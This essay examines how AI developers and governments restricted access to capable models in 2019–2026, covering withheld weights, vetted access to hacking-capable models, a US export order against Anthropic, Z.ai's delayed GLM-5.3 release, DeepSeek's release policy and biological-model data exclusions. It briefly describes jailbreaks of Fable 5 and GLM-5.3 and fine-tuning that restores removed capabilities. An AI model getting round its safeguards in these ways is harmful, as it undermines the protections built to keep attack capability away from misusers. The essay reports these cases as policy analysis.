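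Later events help to show whether OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights out of caution or for commercial reasons. From July 2022 anyone could download BLOOM, which was about the same size as GPT-3, so OpenAI could no longer prevent much misuse by keeping GPT-3 private. It still withheld the weights, and it published no new language model's weights until gpt-oss in August 2025. Fear of misuse may explain the original decision, but it does not explain the later years well. OpenAI may simply have seen no benefit in publishing an obsolete model.

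The GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, its design and the sources of its training text. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out all of these, along with the hardware and the training method, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. He had little reason to exaggerate the role of competition, the less flattering motive. In May 2023, Google announced PaLM 2 without giving its size, though it had given the size of the original PaLM in 2022.

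The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers also changed some of the criteria. Many companies disclosed little even about their energy use, information that would be of little use to criminals. OpenAI predicted in 2018 that it would publish less, and it has, but safety does not seem to have been the main reason.

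### Limits on models that can hack

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is better evidence of caution. About 150 vetted companies and government organisations got access, according to AInauten's *Encryption, spyware, and now Mythos*, a summary of a TechCrunch article. Anthropic makes its money by selling access to its models, and it turned away most of the customers who might have paid for its best one. But it also gained publicity and closer ties to the large companies that used the model.

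In June it found a way to sell to the general public as well. Baptista and Chen report that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same model. Fable has cybersecurity safeguards and is for the general public, while Mythos lacks them and is available only to vetted organisations.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement, which it expanded in August and described in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). Approved security firms and consultancies, such as CrowdStrike and Accenture, can use its strongest cybersecurity models on behalf of clients, but the clients do not get access themselves. Depending on the work, safeguards can include identity checks, agreed limits on what the partner tests, records of use and human oversight. OpenAI offers one level of access for general defence and a more closely controlled one for work such as simulated attacks.

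In 2012, the bird flu experts could not work out how to share two papers with selected readers, because nobody could choose the readers or keep the copies secure. An AI company can choose who uses a model on its own servers and keep the model secure, although outsiders have to trust its choices. It can also charge for access, so it gives up less by restricting a model than a scientist does by withholding a paper.

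That may be why the practice spread. By August, both Anthropic and OpenAI required organisations to register before using the models most capable of attacking software, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Because the two companies compete for the same customers and each accepted some lost business, this is the closest thing to a norm of restraint among leading American developers. However, the norm concerns which customers get access, and neither company had been planning to publish the models' weights.

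### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

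The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known flaws, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

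Other accounts suggest different worries. AInauten's summary mentions both a workaround that Amazon had reported and Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company. The administration also feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse American models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Better safeguards might prevent the workaround, but they would not resolve an objection to a foreign customer.

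#### What the lawyers and critics said

The most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The act lets the Commerce Department inform a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but had never used one to shut out all foreigners.

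Just Security also noted speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. Because the order was secret, outsiders could not check whether this was true or whether a law about weapons covered a chatbot that repairs code.

Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe models, provided the process was fair, transparent, set out in law and grounded in technical facts. It argued that no company can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling every product with one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new frontier models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but its point about consistency is good, because a rule that every product would fail cannot separate the dangerous products from the rest.

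The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation and advised companies to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, described it as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips. The January 2025 rule had already covered some model weights, but officials never enforced it.

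Graylin and Rosenwasser thought the order would show foreign customers that they could lose access to American AI overnight, and so push them towards open Chinese models. They also pointed out that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, so a ban on foreign nationals could lock a company's own engineers out of its best model. They cited Z.ai's launch of GLM-5.2 within days of the order as evidence of the backlash, and considered the timing no coincidence. Z.ai may well have timed and advertised the launch to take advantage of the order, but it must have trained the model beforehand.

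#### The comparison with encryption

EFF, the civil-liberties group that fought the encryption controls of the 1990s, argued that restricting AI models raises the same free-speech concerns, citing the principle that code is speech. The encryption cases give that argument limited support, because they ended without a lasting judgment that the export rules were unconstitutional. Also, Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish code, while Anthropic was selling a service.

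One letter to one company removed Fable worldwide in about a day because nobody had downloaded it. The same letter would have had no effect on a model whose weights were already public. PGP could not be contained because people already had copies, so its history does not support the general conclusion that export controls on software do not work, which TechCrunch drew from it, according to AInauten's summary.

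The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic had added new safeguards to Fable by then, and that Mythos was still open only to some trusted American organisations in early July. The restraint lasted 18 days. Because the government imposed it, it is weak evidence of what developers will do voluntarily, but it does show that access to a model can be suspended and safeguards added when the developer keeps the weights.

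### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after testing the model's security and strengthening its safeguards. It attributed the delay to the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, says this ability "developed faster than we expected" in the later stages of training. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, but seems to have been surprised by how much better the model also became at building attacks.

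Z.ai gave selected security partners early access and planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users of its service. It was already offering GLM-5.3 through ordinary subscriptions, and before the two weeks were up, it published the weights of a smaller model in the same family, GLM-5.3 Flash.

Z.ai released the full weights of GLM-5.3 on the evening of 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The company acknowledged that it could no longer control how people modified or used the model. The licence requires a security review only from organisations that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service, so the requirement might affect a large cloud company but not a criminal.

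Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that to the best of his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. He saw the delay as a sign that Chinese companies were getting better at managing the risks. Wagner was not a detached observer, since Concordia AI and Z.ai jointly produced the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, but anyone who knew of an earlier case could easily have contradicted him.

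| | GPT-2, 2019 | GLM-5.3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated danger | Misleading news, impersonation, spam and abuse | Finding software flaws and building attacks on them |
| Wait for the full weights | 264 days | 14 days |
| End date | None at first | About two weeks, announced in advance |
| Early access | A few research partners | Selected security partners |
| Available to the public meanwhile | Weights of smaller versions | A paid service and a smaller model's weights |
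| Best rival weights | None of equal size until August 2019 | Kimi K3, equal overall but weaker at building attacks |
| Why the delay ended | No strong evidence of misuse, and similar models had appeared | The planned evaluation was over |

Z.ai had better evidence of danger than OpenAI did, because it had test results and OpenAI had mainly its employees' experiments. Z.ai also gave its delay a clear end, as the NSABB had recommended for biology papers and Hugh Zhang had wanted for GPT-2. But a company that has announced a date will find it awkward to change course if the tests go badly. OpenAI decided on the release of each version of GPT-2 separately, so it could wait for more evidence.

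The delay was also no longer than delays that had nothing to do with safety. In July, Moonshot had sold Kimi K3 as a service for about 12 days before it published the weights, and in October Mistral did the same with Large 4 for 23 days. A company gains from this kind of delay because nobody else can host the model yet. Being the only seller for two weeks was hardly a sacrifice for Z.ai, which needed the income. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who called the company's finances "completely unsustainable".

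The effect of the two-week delay is hard to judge. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, but its models had found them before the delay began. The model card gives results from 16 capability tests of GLM-5.3 but none from the safety evaluation. A month later, Anthropic's researchers got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques. So the delay set a precedent for citing safety to explain a decision about weights, but there is little sign that it made these weights safer.

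### Has anyone followed Z.ai?

No other developer appears to have delayed releasing a model's weights explicitly for safety testing between August and early December 2026. Meta comes fairly close with Muse Spark Open, which had extra safety training, but Meta's chief executive had given both commercial and safety reasons for caution.

Z.ai and Moonshot will probably release their next large models late, though for reasons other than restraint. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites insiders who say Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and was now aiming for the end of the year or later. Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. The site blames barriers to distillation and a new American rule on overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting chips they could not import.

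DeepSeek has gone further than Z.ai in its written policy. On 3 December it published a policy under which it might withhold weights altogether, the first in China written specifically for open-weight release, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company will decide separately whether to offer a model as a service and whether to publish its weights. Before publishing them, it will test the model without the service's filters.

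DeepSeek will assess four dangers separately: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. For each, it will compare the new model with the best open-weight model and the leading closed models.

| New model's ability in one area of danger | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Below the best open-weight model | Its ordinary safety assessment |
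| Equal to or above the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Further analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| Equal to or above the leading closed models | Committee approval and a written finding that the remaining risk is safely below the company's limits |

Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee will have at least seven members, drawn from teams that include management, products and operations, and that DeepSeek may invite outside experts when it thinks them necessary. ChinaTechNews adds that the company relies on its experts' judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and has not promised to publish its full analysis of the most capable models. Outsiders may therefore struggle to tell whether DeepSeek has followed its policy.

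A more basic weakness is that the standard loosens whenever a competitor releases a more capable open-weight model, so the least cautious developer would in effect set it for the others. Suppose DeepSeek judged hacking ability by ExploitBench alone and had a model that scored 50%. In mid-August the best open-weight model on that test was Kimi K3, at 32%, so DeepSeek's committee would have had to approve the release. After 28 August the best was GLM-5.3, at 54%, and the same model would have needed only the ordinary assessment.

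TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that DeepSeek is still committed to open weights. The real test will come when it has a model that matches the leading closed ones in some dangerous area, which is also when publishing it would attract the most attention.

### Beijing's talks about foreign access

Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China's government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the discussions, that the commerce ministry had been meeting companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai for about a month to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open (The Straits Times, 8 July 2026). Officials also discussed making the theft or leak of AI technology a national-security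 offence.

Some Chinese legal experts had already proposed a system in May under which developers would only have to register basic open-source tools. More advanced tools would face a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay private or inside China. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported that policy analysts thought the rules might change soon.

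The officials seem to have been motivated more by rivalry than by concern about misuse. They wanted to keep valuable technology at home, and two of the sources said they feared that Washington would use Mythos against Chinese software. In April, the Chinese government had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders.

By early December, the Chinese government had announced no limit on open weights. In a speech on 17 July, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster took this as a sign that the government had not decided how to balance the two. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights ten days after the speech, and Z.ai and others followed. Officials evidently did not consider these releases an unacceptable risk.

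Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to restrict open weights. Running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and Chinese platforms verify their users' identities. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible trigger. If Beijing does act, it will struggle to limit access only for foreigners, because weights published for Chinese users are just as easy to copy abroad. It would have to stop publication or vet everyone who asked for the files.

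### Models trained on biological data

Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. Their developers can leave out data on dangerous organisms and still have a model that most biologists find useful. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, did this with Evo 2, which it released with several partners in February 2025. It published the weights, code and training data, but the data excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The team reported that the model performed poorly on those viruses as a result.

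In 2024, the start-up EvolutionaryScale published the weights of the small version of ESM3, its protein model, after removing viral sequences and listed toxins from the training data. It offered the larger versions only through its own service.

No law required these exclusions, and they make the model less useful to researchers who work on vaccines or antiviral drugs. The developers published most of the work and removed the part they considered dangerous, which is closer to what the biosecurity board tried to do with the bird flu papers than anything chatbot makers have done. The removal was easier to carry out than the redaction the board wanted, since the rest of the model still worked.

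Excluding data from Evo 2's training has been only partly effective. In 2025, Black, Hanke and colleagues found that further training could restore some of the missing ability. The exclusion may still deter people who lack the skill or data for that training, but they are not the people most likely to succeed with a biological weapon.

Restricted access lasted about six months in the best-known case. In May 2024 Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules. Scientists could use it only through a website with a daily limit. DeepMind had consulted biosecurity experts, but its sister company Isomorphic Labs was also using the model to develop drugs. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter complaining that *Nature* had published the paper without the code. In November, DeepMind released the code and began giving the weights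 to academics who applied. The same month, a team at MIT published Boltz-1, a model of similar accuracy that anyone could download and use commercially.

Most developers of biological models have not adopted any such measures. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Many of the tools may not need them, but among the highest-performing tools that reviewers thought had a high potential for misuse, more than 60% were fully open source.

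Biology has another chokepoint that software lacks, because someone has to turn a design into a physical molecule. In March 2024, scientists who design proteins with AI published voluntary commitments. Signatories promised to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening can stop an order even if the model behind it is public, but only if it recognises the design and the customer cannot go to a supplier that does not screen.
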